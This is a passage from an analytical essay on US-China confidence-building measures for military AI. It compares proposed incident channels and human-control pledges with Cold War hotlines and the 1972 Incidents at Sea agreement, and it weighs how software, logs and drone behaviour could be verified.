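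The incident channel has a similar gap. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would call for using it or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed on measures to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to notify the other at once of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and of unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if these could create a risk of war. They also promised advance notice of some missile tests.

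A comparable list for AI might include a weapon that fires without an order, a program that acts outside the network it was meant to defend, and a model that an unknown party has stolen or altered. Governments would argue about the wording of each item, but doing so in advance would save them time during an incident.

### Confidence without control

The political scientist Erica Lonergan calls these steps confidence-building measures, which are voluntary actions that make rivals more transparent to each other and so may reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She argues that people should not judge them as arms control, and points out that they include no enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power between the two.

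That standard is fair, and it weakens the objection about missing limits. A hotline can succeed even if both sides keep their missiles. But it still has to let them communicate, and there are two useful comparisons from the Cold War.

The first restraint is the hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct link between their capitals. It carried written messages by teleprinter, which gave leaders time to think and avoided errors in live translation.

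The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, American carriers sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that Soviet commanders would not mistake them for an attack. The message was believable partly because the Soviets could see the aircraft for themselves, and because the aircraft then did what Johnson had said.

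The second comparison, the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, is closer to the reef case. American and Soviet warships often harassed each other in the 1960s, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. In the agreement, the two navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Naval attachés would pass on complaints, and officers would meet every year to review them.

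Incidents became much less frequent, as John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985. That same year, the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones published an assessment called *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*. Several things help explain the decline. The rules concerned conduct that both crews could see and photograph. Each navy had its own sailors to protect, so each gained from keeping the rules even if nobody punished violations. Neither had to give up a ship or a mission. The naval officers who met every year also understood the problem and mostly kept it out of the newspapers.

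The agreement could not settle disputes over territorial waters. In February 1988, two Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed and where Washington insisted on a right of passage. The navies at the reef would have the same kind of dispute.

### Who would pick up the telephone?

In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), Lora Saalman and Fei Su compare the 2026 US-China summits with the Biden-Xi meetings of 2023 and 2024. Diplomats dominated the earlier meetings, which took place on the sidelines of larger gatherings. In 2026 the leaders travelled to see each other, and trade officials and company heads played a larger role. Saalman and Su think these changes let the two sides address more concrete mechanisms for AI.

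The change brings in people who know how companies build and sell AI. It also makes the Treasury secretary, who has no military command, the American official most closely identified with the channel. The negotiators of the 1972 rules had the authority to discipline a captain who broke them.

A separate military channel could fill the gap. In September, China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), although the Chinese statement gave few details. Connecting this channel to the AI channel would make sense, since the first sign of an AI incident may be a ship or aircraft behaving strangely.

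Military channels between China and the United States have tended to close when they were most needed. China suspended several military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often treated contact as a reward for good behaviour by Washington. Some Chinese analysts also object that safety rules encourage American forces to operate closer to China, as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

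A telephone call is also far too slow to interrupt two network defences that react to each other every second. A hotline could still help the governments understand what happened and stop their forces from acting on it, especially if each side's defences paused for an officer's decision.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Conduct at sea is visible, but the rule that Bessent described concerns what happens inside a command post or a computer. A missile fired by a lieutenant looks the same on radar as one fired by a program, because the ship, launcher and missile are identical. On many weapons, a switch sets whether a person or a program fires.

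Inspectors on board would learn little more. They could watch an officer approve a launch, but the navy could turn on automatic mode the next day. An officer could also approve every recommendation within two seconds, which would satisfy a rule about human involvement without much judgement.

Older arms control dealt with physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Building replacements would have taken time and required factories and test flights, which leave traces. But a navy that deletes a program in front of inspectors may have a copy on another machine, which it can install on the whole fleet overnight.

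Inspectors could partly verify a weapon's software by computing a fingerprint of the approved file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and checking on later visits that it still matches. But a match would show only that the file they checked was unaltered. They would also need to know that the weapon was running that file, that no second program could overrule it, and that the approved version was safe. Nobody can yet tell from a language model's weights whether it will behave safely.

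Inspection also runs into the conflict between openness and secrecy, so each government would want to inspect thoroughly and be inspected superficially.

### Proposals and their weak points

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann outlined a system for recording who approved each use of force by an autonomous weapon. Each entry in the log could contain a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that changing an old entry would create a mismatch with the next one. Rival navies could send each other their latest fingerprint every day. This would reveal nothing about the contents of the logs, but neither navy could later rewrite its log without the other detecting it. After an incident, a navy could disclose the relevant entries to show whether an officer had approved a shot.

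However, a log can be false from the moment it is written. A navy could have a program press the approval button and record an officer's name. Even an accurate log shows only that someone approved, and it may reveal how the navy fights. Logs are therefore better for explaining an accident than for proving that a government keeps its promises.

But they could make the incident channel more useful. Suppose the reef's first state reports that one of its drones attacked because of a fault. Before the message, its rival thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If the first state would send such a message after 90 per cent of accidents, but also after 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as an excuse, the message should raise the rival's estimate of the chance of an accident to 75 per cent. If supporting records were so hard to forge that the first state could produce them after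 only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, the estimate would rise to about 95 per cent, a large difference for a commander deciding whether to fire back.

Governments could also exchange methods of testing AI. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two sides to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges are fairly easy to agree on, because each side can share a method without showing its results. They could prevent some accidents if one country knew of a failure that the other had missed.

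But a good test of how a model fails also shows how to make it fail, so the exchanges would probably cover commercial models and leave out the military systems that matter most. They would also miss hostility that arises only when two systems interact. To look for that, the two sides could run unclassified stand-ins for their systems against each other in a simulated crisis. The results would apply to the real systems only as far as the stand-ins resembled them, and neither navy would want to disclose how close the resemblance was.

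Limits that apply only to nuclear command have the best chance of surviving without inspections, because few systems are involved, the stakes are obvious, and no leader wants to hand the country's most important decision to a machine. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president could personally order a launch based on a warning, target list and summary all produced by AI without violating the statement. Britain, France and the United States made a broader promise in 2022, to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use.

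Extending the US-China statement to warning systems would close part of this gap. It could, for example, require each side to have an independent sensor and a person check any alarm before it reaches the leader. But neither state could verify the other's compliance, because warning systems are among each state's most closely guarded secrets. The limit also wouldn't cover ships and networks, where the two sides' AI systems are most likely to meet.

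A fourth approach is to regulate machines' observable behaviour and let each state use whatever software it likes. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. At the reef, the two states could require drones to keep a minimum distance from crewed ships, to broadcast that they were uncrewed, and never to point a weapon or a targeting radar at another vessel. Both sides could check compliance with ordinary radar and cameras.

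This seems the most promising of the proposals, because it copies the most effective feature of the 1972 rules. It would help less in computer networks, where the victim often cannot see who is acting and a criminal group can be mistaken for a navy. The broadcasts also make a drone easier to find, so both sides would probably switch them off in a war, and the rules would have to prevent clashes before one began.

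### Wider efforts, and who stays out

Many other governments want firmer limits than Washington and Beijing have accepted. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The talks require consensus, so any government can block a result. Their mandate was to produce the elements of a possible new instrument by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons.

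No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with the United States in favour and Russia against. The Assembly's disarmament committee passed a similar text 156 to 5 in November 2025, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it.

A series of summits on the responsible military use of AI shows the same retreat. The table gives the American and Chinese positions on the summits' nonbinding texts and on a separate nonbinding declaration that the United States launched in 2023.

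| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American-led political declaration, 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The first text was the vaguest, which may be why both countries could accept it. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The two powers whose systems are most likely to meet have moved away from these wider forums and started talking directly to each other. Direct talks could produce rules better suited to encounters between their systems, but they leave out other states with capable drones and network weapons, including Russia.

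Britain wants to bring the large powers back into one agreement. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so the plan has a better starting point than it would at a summit that some of them avoid. But the G20 decides by consensus, and of the compact's provisions, governments would least want independent checks to apply to their armed forces. As of December 2026, the compact is only a proposal.

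### What a cheap promise can do

The hopeful view is that the Chinese and American governments both fear that military AI could escalate a conflict. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that it could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. She adds that Beijing also sees a danger to the Communist Party's own rule. American officials have less reason to fear for their own rule, but they do not want a program to start a war with a nuclear power either. In the ABC News report, Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, interprets the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

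Sceptics answer that the promises required no sacrifice. Neither government has given up a weapon, opened its computers to inspection or accepted a penalty. According to the Straits Times report, when Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In the interview about human control, Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. These statements would give planners in Beijing little reason to slow down.

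How well an unverified promise not to automate restrains rival powers depends on what each side would gain by breaking it. If neither wants a machine to decide on nuclear war, both will keep the promise without inspectors, as the American and Soviet navies mostly kept the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The promise then changes little about what either would have done, although it may calm a rival who was thinking of automating out of fear. In missile defence and network defence, however, a side that secretly removes the delay of human decisions could win an exchange it would otherwise lose. An unverified promise is weak in those areas, and it will probably get weaker as machines get faster.

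The sceptics therefore have the better case about the parts of war where automation is most tempting. But a promise that demands little can still make later, more demanding steps easier. To explain a rule to each other, officials must decide what counts as a major operation, and an officer who objects to an automatic system can cite the president's agreement. The incident channel will face a harder test the first time a government has to use it to admit that its own system failed, because the admission would give its rival useful information.
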